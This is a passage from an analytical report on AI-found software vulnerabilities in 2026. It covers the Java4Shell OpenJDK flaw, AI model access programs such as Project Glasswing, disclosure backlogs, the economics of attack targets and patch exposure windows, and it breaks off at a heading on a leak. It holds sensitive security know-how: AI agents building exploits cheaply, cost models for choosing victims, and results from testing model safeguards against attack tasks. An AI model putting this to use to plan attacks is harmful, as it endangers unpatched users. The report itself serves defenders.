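Java programs need another program, called a runtime, to run them. Customers install a runtime on their servers or receive one inside a product they bought. Most runtimes come from one open-source project, OpenJDK. Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Red Hat distribute their own builds of it, so a customer who changes distributor still runs largely the same code.

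On 17 November 2026 the security company Calif published a flaw in OpenJDK, CVE-2026-114938, which it named Java4Shell. The flaw was in the code that decodes Base64, a common way of writing binary data as text that programs use for logins and file uploads. OpenJDK has a fast, hand-written version of this decoder for certain recent processors. Given some kinds of malformed text, this version miscalculated a length and wrote past the end of the memory reserved for the result. This could crash the runtime or reveal nearby data. With considerably more work, an attacker could use it to take over the server without a password. Java normally prevents this kind of error, but parts of the runtime are written in lower-level languages that do not.

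Calif's *Java4Shell* (2026) reports that Calif researcher Quang Luong found the flaw in an hour and built the first working exploit in two more hours, using less than $200 of AI computing. Luong used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to Otto's *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (2026). A month earlier, Calif had used AI in the same way to find serious flaws in PHP, a language behind many websites.

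The $200 does not include Luong's time or the effort Calif had already put into methods for directing AI agents. Luong had also learned from an earlier phone project that a memory error that looks useless can sometimes lead to a takeover. But even at a hypothetical rate of $500 an hour, three hours of work and the computing come to $1,700, which is close to the lower cost in the model. Schwartz and Bar (2026), in *CVE-2026-114938 OpenJDK RCE (Java4Shell)*, write that an AI system at their company, the cloud security firm Wiz, also found the flaw and built a proof-of-concept exploit within two hours, before Calif's full details were out.

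Clues to the flaw were public for months before Calif reported it to Oracle on 24 October. According to CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026), a user posted a report of unexplained Java crashes on GitHub on 9 June, and a developer whom Oracle later credited traced their cause on 8 September. An attacker who followed up the crash reports could have found the flaw long before the fix.

#### What it put at risk

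Calif took over default installations of six widely used products without logging in:

- Keycloak and PingFederate, which manage logins for an organization's other systems
- Jira and Confluence, which hold a company's tasks and internal documents
- Jenkins and Artifactory, which programmers use to build and store software before release

It also took over five products, including the search engine Elasticsearch and the messaging system Kafka, after logging in with a valid account. CrowdSec, whose software detects attacks on its users' servers, pointed out that the first group is especially dangerous. An attacker who controls a login system can get into whatever it protects, and one who controls a build system may be able to tamper with the software a company ships.

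Attackers could target clients as well as servers. A researcher known as samczsun showed that a malicious server could compromise a Java program that merely connected to it.

Several conditions limited the danger. The flaw affected Java 17.0.6 and later, and only on processors with a particular set of instructions, which Intel's server chips have had since Ice Lake and AMD's since Zen 4. The application also had to decode text from the attacker. Servers with ARM processors and standard installations of Java 8 and 11 were safe. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out popular types of cloud machine with the affected chips.

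The most important limit was that no single exploit worked on every application. An attacker needs one suited to how each application handles the text and arranges its memory (Arntz, 2026, *Java4Shell*). This helps explain why Calif scored the flaw's severity at 9.2 out of 10, while Oracle scored it at 8.1 and described it as difficult to exploit. The two also used different versions of the scoring system.

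#### One flaw, many products

The need for separate exploits changes the threshold calculation. Java has an enormous market share, but an attacker who must adapt an exploit to each Java product earns money only from the products worth that effort. Schwartz and Bar therefore expected attackers to target common Java applications, where the same builds and memory layouts recur across victims. They added that a motivated attacker might use AI to tailor an exploit to a company's in-house program.

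A shared component still helps attackers because they pay only once to find its flaw. In the invented $1 million market, suppose that finding a flaw costs $150,000 and fitting an exploit to each product costs $50,000. A product with an 8% share brings in $80,000, so attacking it alone would lose $120,000. But if six competing products with 8% each contain the same flawed component, an attacker can take $480,000 from them for $450,000. Once someone publishes the flaw, attackers no longer have to pay the $150,000, and each product is worth attacking by itself.

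AI reduces the work involved in both steps. Calif built its first exploits with a lot of human direction, and then its AI agents produced most of the later ones almost unaided. The lack of a universal exploit is therefore a weaker protection than it would have been a few years ago. Gal Elbaz of Oligo Security told Otto that attackers still had to account for the hardware, the settings and the application, but could clearly overcome these barriers.

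#### Attacks since the announcement

GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, recorded no attempts to exploit the flaw in the first few hours (*Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938) Activity 2026*, 2026). Kovacs reported on 19 November that attempts had begun but that nobody had confirmed a successful attack. CrowdSec dates the first attempt in its own data to 24 November, when a scanner named after the flaw probed four machines.

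CrowdSec then narrowed its detection rule. Between 25 and 29 November, installations with the new rule reported one matching request, from a Microsoft address that CrowdSec considers safe. More than 16,000 installations had the rule by 29 November. CrowdSec's public tracker still showed 20 to 35 suspicious addresses a day, probably because it included alerts from the earlier rule. On 27 November, the flaw was still not in CISA's catalog of exploited flaws.

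Copy Fail reached that catalog within two days, but a working exploit for it was public. For Java4Shell, Calif held back the exploits that take over particular products so that users had time to update, and the tools others have published only crash the runtime. The lack of attacks is therefore only weak evidence that the flaw is hard to exploit. That evidence also covers less than two weeks, and such data might not show a careful attacker who chose a few valuable targets.

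CISA told organizations to look for affected copies of Java inside other companies' products, as well as the copies they had installed themselves (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of 'Java4Shell,' an AI-found Java bug*). Oracle released the Java fix in its November update, which covered 652 flaws across its products. Administrators who could not update at once could switch off the fast decoder, with some loss of speed.

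Few programs need to decode Base64 at such speed, but every user of an affected version received the fast decoder and its risk. Calif proposed using AI to find and remove code that most users don't need. This would reduce the number of flaws that customers share without making anyone change supplier. Calif acknowledged that other code may depend on code that looks unused, so someone has to find those hidden dependencies and test what remains.

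### Flaws found, flaws exploited, organizations harmed

Counts of flaws found, flaws exploited and organizations harmed measure different things, but discussions of AI and security often switch between them without saying so. Java4Shell, found in 2026, and MOVEit each count as one flaw, although Java4Shell had no confirmed victims by the end of November and MOVEit harmed more than 2,700 organizations.

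| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | fewer than 50,000 | more than 100,000 by 13 November |
| Flaws disclosed and exploited | 127, or about 10.5 a month | 141 by the end of August, or about 18 a month |
| Zero-days | about 8 a month | about 11 a month |
| Organizations harmed | no complete count | no complete count |

The first row shows the number of new CVEs, which was already rising before models became good at finding flaws. Submissions to the US government's vulnerability database grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to CISA figures that Greig cites. But the number of new CVEs rose faster in 2026 than experts expected. In late September they forecast about 96,000 for the year, and the total passed that figure about seven weeks before the year ended.

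The second and third rows come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Google's researchers compared the flaws disclosed each month with those they knew attackers had used. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Flaws the researchers rated high-risk, meaning an attacker can use them to do direct damage without overcoming any major obstacle, rose from 131 to 350 a month (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*). These flaws still made up only about 3% of the total.

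Google's count of 141 exploited flaws equals about one in every 400 of the roughly 57,000 flaws disclosed from January to August. The 2025 totals give nearly the same share, so on these figures exploited flaws have grown about as fast as disclosed ones.

Rosendahl (2026), in Cisco Talos's *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*, found a wider gap between the growth in reported vulnerabilities and the growth in exploited ones. By the end of September, CVEs had risen by 105% in a year, while CISA's catalog of exploited flaws had grown by 37%, compared with 30% the year before. Rosendahl concluded that the discovery of a flaw does not mean attackers will exploit it, and that 2026 had not brought a flood of zero-days.

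The two sets of figures conflict partly because they count different things. Google's count covers flaws that became public and came under attack in the same period. CISA adds old flaws to its catalog whenever it learns of attacks on them, and about a third of the exploited flaws in Rosendahl's analysis dated from 2025 or earlier. Because old flaws are added steadily, the catalog grows more slowly than the number of new ones. Both counts also exclude undetected attacks, as Google Threat Intelligence Group warns about its own tally of 90 zero-days in 2025.

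In Google's figures, zero-days rose from about 8 a month to about 11, while exploited flaws that attackers first used after they were public rose from roughly 3 a month to roughly 7. The second increase fits the researchers' suspicion that attackers are using AI to study fixes. The researchers give the example of a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which another security company's AI agent had found. Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days of the announcement, and five more within a week.

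The security company Rapid7 reached a similar result for the third quarter of 2026. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average. If attackers mostly work from published fixes, customers who must install the fixes themselves are most at risk.

None of these studies breaks down exploited flaws by the supplier's market share, so they cannot directly show whether attackers are moving to smaller suppliers. Google found high-risk flaws in the products of a wider range of suppliers than before, but researchers discovered those flaws, and attackers may behave differently. Known attacks still concentrate on programs that companies expose to the internet and on network security devices. The security devices accounted for about 14% of the exploited flaws in Google's study.

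#### Why exploitation has grown less than discovery

Attackers do not need most of the flaws that researchers find. Microsoft published 975 flaws in its September 2026 update, and attackers used only three of them, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026). An attacker who already has a reliable way into Windows can earn little more from another hundred flaws.

Finding a flaw is also only part of the cost of a crime, because a gang still has to break into each victim, look for something valuable, negotiate and launder the money. Suppose this work costs $9 per firm in the invented market. The attacker then keeps $1 per firm instead of $10, and an attack that costs $2,000 to prepare breaks even at a market share of 2% instead of 0.2%. Small suppliers would regain part of their old protection, unless AI made the rest of the work cheaper too. In Rapid7's data for the third quarter,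 AI appeared in only 8% of the incidents it tracked. That is probably an underestimate, since investigators can rarely tell whether a person or a model wrote an exploit.

The number of organizations harmed is the hardest of the three to measure because victims often keep quiet and some never learn that an attacker got in. Attackers could easily do less harm in a year with 141 exploited flaws than in a year with 127 if one of the 127 was in a product like MOVEit. For a shared supplier, it is useful to know how many customers an exploit would reach and what attackers would find there, but a count of flaws doesn't measure either.

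Dontje argues that the surge in discoveries will eventually subside. Models are finding errors in decades of old code in widely used programs, and the supply of those errors is finite. Once suppliers have fixed them and use AI to check new code before release, there should be fewer flaws left to find. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in November that he saw signs that the number of AI-prompted patches had peaked, according to an article listed by Hendrix and Faler. But monthly CVE records were still rising in October, and programmers are also using AI to write new code, which introduces new errors.

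If Dontje is right, the cost of finding a usable flaw will rise again, and a product will need a larger market share to be worth attacking. This will happen first for suppliers that can search their own code thoroughly before attackers do. Large companies have an advantage, partly because AI developers have given some of them early access to their strongest models, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing. Small suppliers may have to wait longer for access, while attackers can already search their code for a few thousand dollars or less.

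## How large suppliers get to fix flaws first

A supplier can search its code for flaws with the same kinds of models that attackers use, and it has some advantages over attackers. Its programmers know what each part of the program is meant to do, they have the source code of commercial products that outsiders get only in compiled form, and they can release a fix themselves. Anyone can read open-source code, so its maintainers are ahead of attackers only if they have a stronger model or use one sooner.

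### From scan to fix

The model reads the code and looks for places where an outsider's input could make the program misbehave. It then tests each possible flaw, for example by writing an input that crashes the program. Many copies of the model can search different parts of the code at the same time.

A person or a second model then has to confirm each finding by repeating the attack on a fresh copy of the program, and check whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, whether anyone has already reported the flaw and how severe it is. If the code belongs to someone else, the finder tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to respond. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the usual convention, under which the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if one appears sooner.

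The maintainers write a fix and test that it doesn't break anything else. AI can help with this too, but The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written fixes can introduce new flaws. The supplier then releases the fix and discloses the flaw, usually with a CVE number. A company that scans its own code has no one to notify, and the CVE system does not require it to assign numbers to flaws it finds itself.

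Finding flaws is now the fast part of fixing software. Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) relayed the May totals to a security mailing list.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
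| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

One backlog consists of findings waiting to be checked before they go to maintainers. By November, the six outside security firms that check findings for Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966, about one in six, and judged 94% of those to be real. Anthropic also sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything it had.

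Reported flaws also wait in a queue for maintainers to fix them. Between the two dates in the table, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that pace they would need nearly four years to fix the 4,458 that remain. This estimate overstates the problem, because fixes come later than reports and some maintainers repair a flaw without announcing it. But in May, when the backlog was a third as long, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

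Some reports are also wrong. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a free data-transfer program built into many other products. Of 34 reports that curl has published, the project rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to judge nine, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities. VulnCheck argues that this casts doubt on the 94% figure. But the two numbers measure different things, because the 94% covers findings that the outside firms reviewed, and it counts a flaw as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer declines to fix it. VulnCheck makes a stronger point when it says that unchecked reports leave maintainers to do the checking.

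VulnCheck also counts 217 fixes, not 629. Its researcher Patrick Garrity counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches and withholds most details until a finding's deadline has passed, which may explain part of the gap. On either count, maintainers have fixed only a small share of the reported flaws.

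### Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic did not release it to the public. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to the model so that they could repair their software before similar models became common. The launch partners were the three largest cloud providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google), Apple, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

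In June Anthropic admitted 150 more organizations to the program, bringing the total to about 200. The new members came from 15 countries and from industries such as power and healthcare. Anthropic declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack on just one could affect more than 100 million people. The program therefore first served the suppliers that the most people depended on.

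After one month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, mostly in their own software. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 errors in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Cloudflare runs much of its software itself as a hosted service, so it could fix such errors without its customers doing anything.

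By October, Anthropic put its partners' total for April to July at at least 129,000 confirmed flaws of all severities, The Hacker News reported. Its own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500. More than 33,000 of the combined total were high or critical, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher because only some partners had answered its survey. The announcement did not include how many flaws the partners had fixed. The low repair rate in open-source software is a poor guide to that number, because the partners pay people to fix their own code.

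Anthropic has widened access in stages:

- **August:** Companies with an enterprise subscription could scan their own code with Claude Mythos 5, the successor model. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't give the model other instructions, which makes it harder to misuse.
- **October:** Security teams could apply for one of three levels of access, and Project Glasswing's members moved to the highest. The lowest, Defense Access, is open to individual researchers and open-source maintainers.

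In a test with the model Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's safeguards blocked 46 of 50 attack tasks for users with Defense Access. At the next level up, Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. A small supplier with Defense Access can therefore find and confirm flaws but will struggle to test how far an attacker could get with them.

OpenAI runs a similar program called Daybreak, which gained two levels, Blue and Red, in August (TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its GPT-6 Astra model trained for security work, and offered it first to selected Red customers. Given known Linux flaws, the model built working exploits for 948 of them, while an earlier OpenAI model had managed 166 with the same tools (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and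 Rates It Critical* (2026)). This ability endangers anyone who has not yet installed the fixes, which is a reason to restrict the model even if it never finds a new flaw.

Both companies favor vetted customers, but they spend differently on everyone else. Anthropic has offered $100 million of free model use to Glasswing participants, $35 million more to organizations that help secure open-source software, and $4 million in donations. OpenAI offers defenders $1 billion in credits. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that the company also works with the security firm Trail of Bits, whose engineers check findings before maintainers see them and help with the fixes. Credits pay for more scanning and some help with fixes, while the engineers do work that volunteer maintainers lack time for.

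### Firefox and Microsoft

Mozilla's work on Firefox is the best-documented case of a supplier using these models early. In two weeks at the start of 2026, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 flaws in the browser. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Mythos Preview then found 271 more, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 in April. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total that month, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

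Mozilla delivers Firefox updates directly to users, so most of them received these fixes automatically. It also keeps its reports of fixed flaws private until most users have the new version. In September it began releasing new versions more often, which shortens the time users are exposed to flaws.

Firefox's CVE totals exaggerate the change. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla used to assign one CVE to many memory errors found by its own staff and now publishes each error separately. The April fix figures are a better measure because they count bugs rather than CVEs.

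Microsoft's monthly security updates have also grown. It fixed 622 flaws in July 2026, a record at the time, and 975 in September. The two figures are only roughly comparable because published totals depend on which products are counted. Microsoft had said in the spring that its updates would keep growing for some time.

Large suppliers can fix flaws quickly because the people who receive the findings are paid to act on them. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning product fixed more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. Anthropic said open-source projects were slower because their fixes usually depend on volunteers, while the customers were fixing their own code. Early access to a stronger model therefore explains only part of large suppliers' lead.

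### Why it helps to start with the most widely used software

Scanning a program costs roughly the same however many people use it. Suppose a thorough search, with the checking and repairs that follow, costs $500,000. That is 5 cents per user for a product with 10 million users, but $500 per user for one with 1,000, and the smaller product's supplier may decide it can't afford the search. If the 10 million users were split among ten competing products of similar size, the suppliers would have to spend $5 million in total to protect them equally well.

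The need to restrict access is another reason to give a model to large suppliers first. An AI company has to check every organization that gets the model, because one careless or dishonest user could expose everyone else to attack. It can reach most computer users by vetting a few dozen large suppliers, but reaching as many people through small suppliers would mean vetting thousands.

Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. An attacker could have forged the certificates that prove a website's identity and made a fake bank site look genuine. As with libwebp, one correction to the shared component served every product maker. However, each device still needs an update from its manufacturer, and Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed when the maintainers release the repair, even if no one has installed it.

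### Who waits

The suppliers that benefit least from this arrangement are often those newly at risk because AI has made attacks easier. A small commercial supplier without an enterprise subscription could not apply for Anthropic's strongest model until October, six months after Microsoft and Google got it. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate program from the start, but many work alone and unpaid and have little time to use the model.

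Project Glasswing's partners had agreed to keep their findings private, which at first added to their advantage over other companies. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic lifted this restriction in the second month. When a partner finds a flaw in a component that hundreds of companies use, the others need to know as soon as a fix exists. A secrecy agreement would leave them exposed to anyone who found the same flaw independently.

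The main reply is that a wider release would have helped attackers too. Defenders need time to fix the flaws they find, while an attacker needs only one working exploit, so giving everyone the model on the same day would probably have favored attackers. Small suppliers outside the program could also have checked their own code with commercially available tools like the one Calif used to find Java4Shell.

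This reply is convincing for the first few months, but less so later. If small suppliers mainly lacked access, opening the program to them in October would have solved their problem. The maintainers' backlog suggests they also lack people to check and fix the findings. If so, more scanning would add to the backlog. They would gain more from paid engineers or from reports with suggested fixes, which Anthropic says it tries to provide where it can.

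### Lists of unfixed flaws

Every organization that finds flaws faster than it can fix them builds up a list of unfixed flaws that attackers would want to steal. The list includes instructions for reproducing each confirmed flaw, so a thief would not need to repeat the slow work of confirming them. Anthropic holds details of thousands of open-source flaws, and its partners hold lists for their own products.

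Attackers have stolen information about unfixed flaws from software suppliers. Mozilla disclosed in 2015 that an attacker had broken into an account on its bug-tracking system and could read 185 private reports, 53 of them about severe flaws. Mozilla had already released fixes for 43 of the 53 when the attacker saw them, but the attacker used one of the remaining ten against Firefox users. Reuters reported in 2017 that hackers had broken into Microsoft's internal database of unfixed flaws in 2013.

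Concentration makes such a list more valuable to a thief, because a flaw in a popular product exposes more victims, and a company that scans many suppliers' code collects flaws in hundreds of products in one place. For a flaw that is still private, Anthropic's public disclosure ledger shows only a hash, a code computed from the report that later proves what Anthropic knew and when, but the full report still has to be stored somewhere.

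Supporters of the arrangement can answer that the flaws existed before anyone listed them. Someone who steals the list saves only the work of finding and confirming the same flaws, and that work is getting easier. This argument is good for the thousands of suspected flaws that no one has checked but weaker for confirmed flaws, because confirming a flaw is still slow.

Holding back reports until maintainers have time doesn't solve the problem either, because the flaws stay on Anthropic's list instead of the maintainers'. The Mozilla case suggests that fixing flaws quickly protects better, since 43 of the 53 severe reports were of little use to the thief. A large supplier that scans its own products and repairs them in weeks can keep its list short. For volunteer projects, the list grows with every scan unless someone pays for the repairs.

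### Whether flaws run out

Dontje's prediction that the surge in discoveries will subside depends on each program having a limited number of flaws. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, also called the defects "finite" and said defenders could at last find them all, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tested this idea in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security. They traced each flaw reported over seven and a half years to the version in which it first appeared. About 62% had been in the code since before the study began. Reports of these old flaws became less frequent over time, which suggests that fewer remained. But the decline was slow, since half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years to be reported.

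The study could count only flaws that people had found. In 2026 Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. That flaw was in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. A falling rate of discovery may therefore mean that searchers have found all the flaws their methods can find, while many others remain.

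If new methods do empty the stock of flaws, monthly fixes should rise sharply and then fall back to their earlier level. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, its programmers add 10 a month with new code, and people find and fix 1% of the total each month. Fixes then match new flaws, so the total stays at 1,000. Now suppose a model finds half of the flaws each month and the supplier fixes them immediately. The supplier fixes 500 in the first month, 255 in the second and 133 in the third. Within a year it is fixing about 10 a month again, but only about 20 flaws remain.

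In the long run, the number of fixes depends on how many new flaws programmers add, and better search only lowers the number of flaws left in the code. If programmers used AI to write twice as much code at the same error rate, the supplier would settle at 20 fixes a month, with about 40 flaws remaining.

If flaws become 50 times rarer, finding one might cost an attacker 50 times as much, which would also change which suppliers are worth attacking. In the invented market of the previous section, the cost of attacking a cleaned-up product would rise from $2,000 to $100,000, so attacking it would be worthwhile only if more than 10% of firms used it. A small supplier that had cleaned up its code would be safe again, while one that had not would still be worth attacking if just over 0.2% of firms used its product. A supplier with half of the market would remain a target even after a thorough cleanup.

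Firefox offers some evidence on how quickly the stock of undiscovered flaws falls. Mozilla had been scanning the browser with strong models since February, yet in November GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, and showed that 30 known ones were more serious than Mozilla had thought. Some of the 81 may have come from recent code, but the others suggest that each stronger model can find flaws that earlier ones missed. Suppliers may therefore have to repeat the search with every new generation of models.

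Torvalds said in November that AI-prompted Linux patches seemed to have peaked. That is consistent with a shrinking stock of flaws, because the number of fixes in the calculation also falls steeply after the first months. It is equally consistent with the people running the models having moved on to other projects, or with Linux's reviewers being unable to accept patches any faster. The next strong model will help to separate these explanations. If it finds few old flaws in Linux, the stock has shrunk, but if it finds hundreds, patches peaked because the current models had run out of flaws they could find.

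## How quickly one fix reaches every customer

The danger during the exposure window depends on how fast customers install a fix and how soon attackers start using the flaw.

### The exposure window in numbers

Suppose N systems have a flaw when the supplier releases the fix, and half of the remaining unfixed systems receive it every h days. After t days, N × 2^(−t/h) systems are still unfixed. If attacks begin s days after the release, adding up the unfixed systems for every day from then on gives

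exposure = N × (h / ln 2) × 2^(−s/h)

The unit is the system-day, one unfixed system that attackers can use for one day. The average time a system stays unfixed is h / ln 2, where ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. The last factor is the share of systems still unfixed when attacks begin.

Take an invented case with a million systems and attacks that begin after one day.

| Half of the rest fixed every | Unfixed when attacks begin | Unfixed after 30 days | Exposure in system-days |
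|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 500,000 | about 0 | 0.7 million |
| 5 days | about 871,000 | about 16,000 | 6.3 million |
| 30 days | about 977,000 | 500,000 | 42 million |

Customers in the last row patch 30 times more slowly than those in the first, but their exposure is about 59 times as large because half of the first group are already safe when the attacks start.

If AI cut the attackers' preparation from seven days to one, the slow group's exposure would rise by only 15%, from about 37 million system-days to 42 million, because most of those systems would still be unfixed on day seven. The fast group's exposure would rise 64-fold, from about 11,000 system-days to 0.7 million. Faster attackers would therefore remove much of the safety that quick updates provide, although the slow group would still be far more exposed.

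If attacks begin d days before the release, no customer can have the fix during those days, so the exposure is N × (d + h / ln 2). A four-day head start raises the fast group's exposure to 5.4 million system-days and the slow group's to 47 million.

The model leaves out systems that nobody ever fixes. If 5% of the million systems never receive the fix, they add about 18 million system-days of exposure in the first year. With h at one day, that is 26 times the total for the other 95%.

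System-days also measure attackers' opportunity, not harm. The gang behind the MOVEit thefts copied most of its files within a few days, so the first days of exposure did far more damage than later ones. Installing a fix does not remove an attacker who is already inside the system. Patching speed also varies, since customers hurry when they read about attacks and slow down when news coverage fades.

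### Four speeds

A fix to a hosted service reaches all customers at once. The exposure is zero if the supplier makes the fix before attacks begin, and N system-days for each day it is late. A slow supplier can therefore leave more exposure than self-updating software. If a supplier needs three days to repair a service with a million customers, and attacks start after one day, the exposure is 2 million system-days, about three times as much as for self-updating software with an h of one day. Outsiders can rarely measure how fast suppliers repair hosted services, because the repairs may never get a CVE number.

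Fixes usually take days to reach users of browsers and operating systems that update themselves. On Windows, Chrome checks for a new version about every five hours, and its reminder to restart changes color after about two, four and seven days. For companies' Windows computers, Microsoft's Autopatch update service aims to bring 95% of eligible machines up to date within 21 days. If patching followed the model, meeting that target would mean an h of about 4.9 days. The target applies to computers that Microsoft helps to manage, and a company that manages its own can postpone the monthly Windows updates by up to 30 days.

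Customers take weeks to patch the servers they maintain themselves. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) found that organizations fully repaired only about 54% of the flaws that attackers were already using in firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a company's network during the year. The median repair took 32 days. The 30-day row of the table is therefore realistic, and the assumption that only 5% of systems are never fixed is optimistic.

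Testing accounts for much of the delay. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* explains that large organizations test updates first because an update might break their systems. But a customer can move faster. In *php2shell* (2026), Eser Deniz, who maintains more than 300 websites, describes updating all of them within 24 hours of the October 2026 PHP release. Deniz attributes the speed to already having upgrade scripts and a list of which version each server ran. The post promotes the tool that held the list, but the explanation is plausible, since a team without a list has to find its servers before it can fix them.

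Fixes to components inside other products reach customers most slowly, because each product maker has to issue its own update first. If the maker takes 20 days and attacks begin after one day, all one million systems stay exposed for 19 days before anyone can patch. With an h of 30 days after that, the total is 62 million system-days, compared with 42 million for software that customers get directly. The copies of Java inside other companies' products, which CISA told organizations in November to look for, have this extra delay.

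Attacks now often begin before the slower kinds of supply have started delivering a fix. VulnCheck found that in the first half of 2025, attackers used about 32% of newly exploited flaws on or before the day the CVE appeared. Rapid7's average of three days for severe flaws in the third quarter of 2026 is consistent with this. EconoTimes' *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders’ Patch Window* (2026) reports that Shane Fry of the security company RunSafe told Reuters that AI lets researchers turn a flaw into an exploit in hours, when they once needed weeks or months. In the same article, curl's Daniel Stenberg objected that the flaws AI finds can be odd and hard to exploit. Both can be right, because Rapid7's average excludes the many flaws that attackers never use.

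### Log4j, a component with no update route

In late November 2021, a security team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba reported a flaw in Log4j, a Java logging component, to the volunteers who maintain it. The flaw, known as Log4Shell, became public on 9 and 10 December, but Cloudflare later found signs of attacks from 1 December in its records. Attackers could reach the flaw easily because programs log almost everything that strangers send them.

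The volunteers had a fixed version ready when the flaw became public, but they didn't know who used Log4j and had no way to send it to them. Many users didn't know they had Log4j, because it had come with other software. A week later, Google's Open Source Insights team examined the affected packages in the main public collection of Java code. More than 80% of them included Log4j indirectly, through other packages, often five levels down. If the maintainer at each of five levels takes a week to release a version with the fix, the customer at the end of the chain waits five weeks for something to install. Programmers can sometimes skip the chain by forcing their own product to use the new version, but only if they know the product contains Log4j and can rebuild it.

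The first fix was also incomplete. The volunteers released two more versions over the next week or so, and customers who had installed the first one immediately had to update again.

In July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded that Log4Shell was "endemic" and that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. One federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response, about 16 years of full-time work for one person. The board also found less exploitation than many experts had predicted.

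In December 2023, two years after the announcement, the code-scanning company Veracode still found Log4Shell in 2.8% of the applications it examined. The share of vulnerable applications that stayed vulnerable must have been larger, because the 2.8% is a share of all applications, including those that never had the flaw. With an h of 30 days, fewer than one in ten million of the original systems would have remained unfixed by then. The study's more widely quoted figure, 38%, mostly counts old versions of Log4j with other problems.

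### PHP in October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell. WordPress, Drupal and many other website programs are written in PHP, and nearly 70% of the world's websites needed the update, according to *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026).

Both flaws were in the parts of PHP that manage memory and handle errors. If a visitor's request hit PHP's memory limit at a particular moment, PHP could keep half-prepared data and later treat it as valid. On one common type of server, a stranger could trigger this flaw before any of the website's own code ran, and take over the server. The other flaw let an error in one request leave PHP with a pointer to memory it had since released, which the next request might use.

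#### Two years to a fix

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes the delay in fixing the memory-limit problem. In 2024 the foundation, which pays some of the language's developers, arranged PHP's first outside security audit in years. While fixing one of the audit's findings, a developer noticed the first signs of the problem. The security team drafted several fixes, but each would have broken existing programs, created new ways to crash servers or required changes to many third-party add-ons. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix. Nobody had yet shown that an attacker could exploit the problem, so the work stalled and restarted for months.

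That changed on 11 August 2026, when Calif and OpenAI separately reported working attacks that exploited the same underlying flaw. Fixing it took 71 days, and the foundation's security staff eventually worked through weekends. The flaw was dangerous because so many websites depend on PHP. That also slowed the fix, since any change to memory management could break programs the developers had never seen.

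#### The leak

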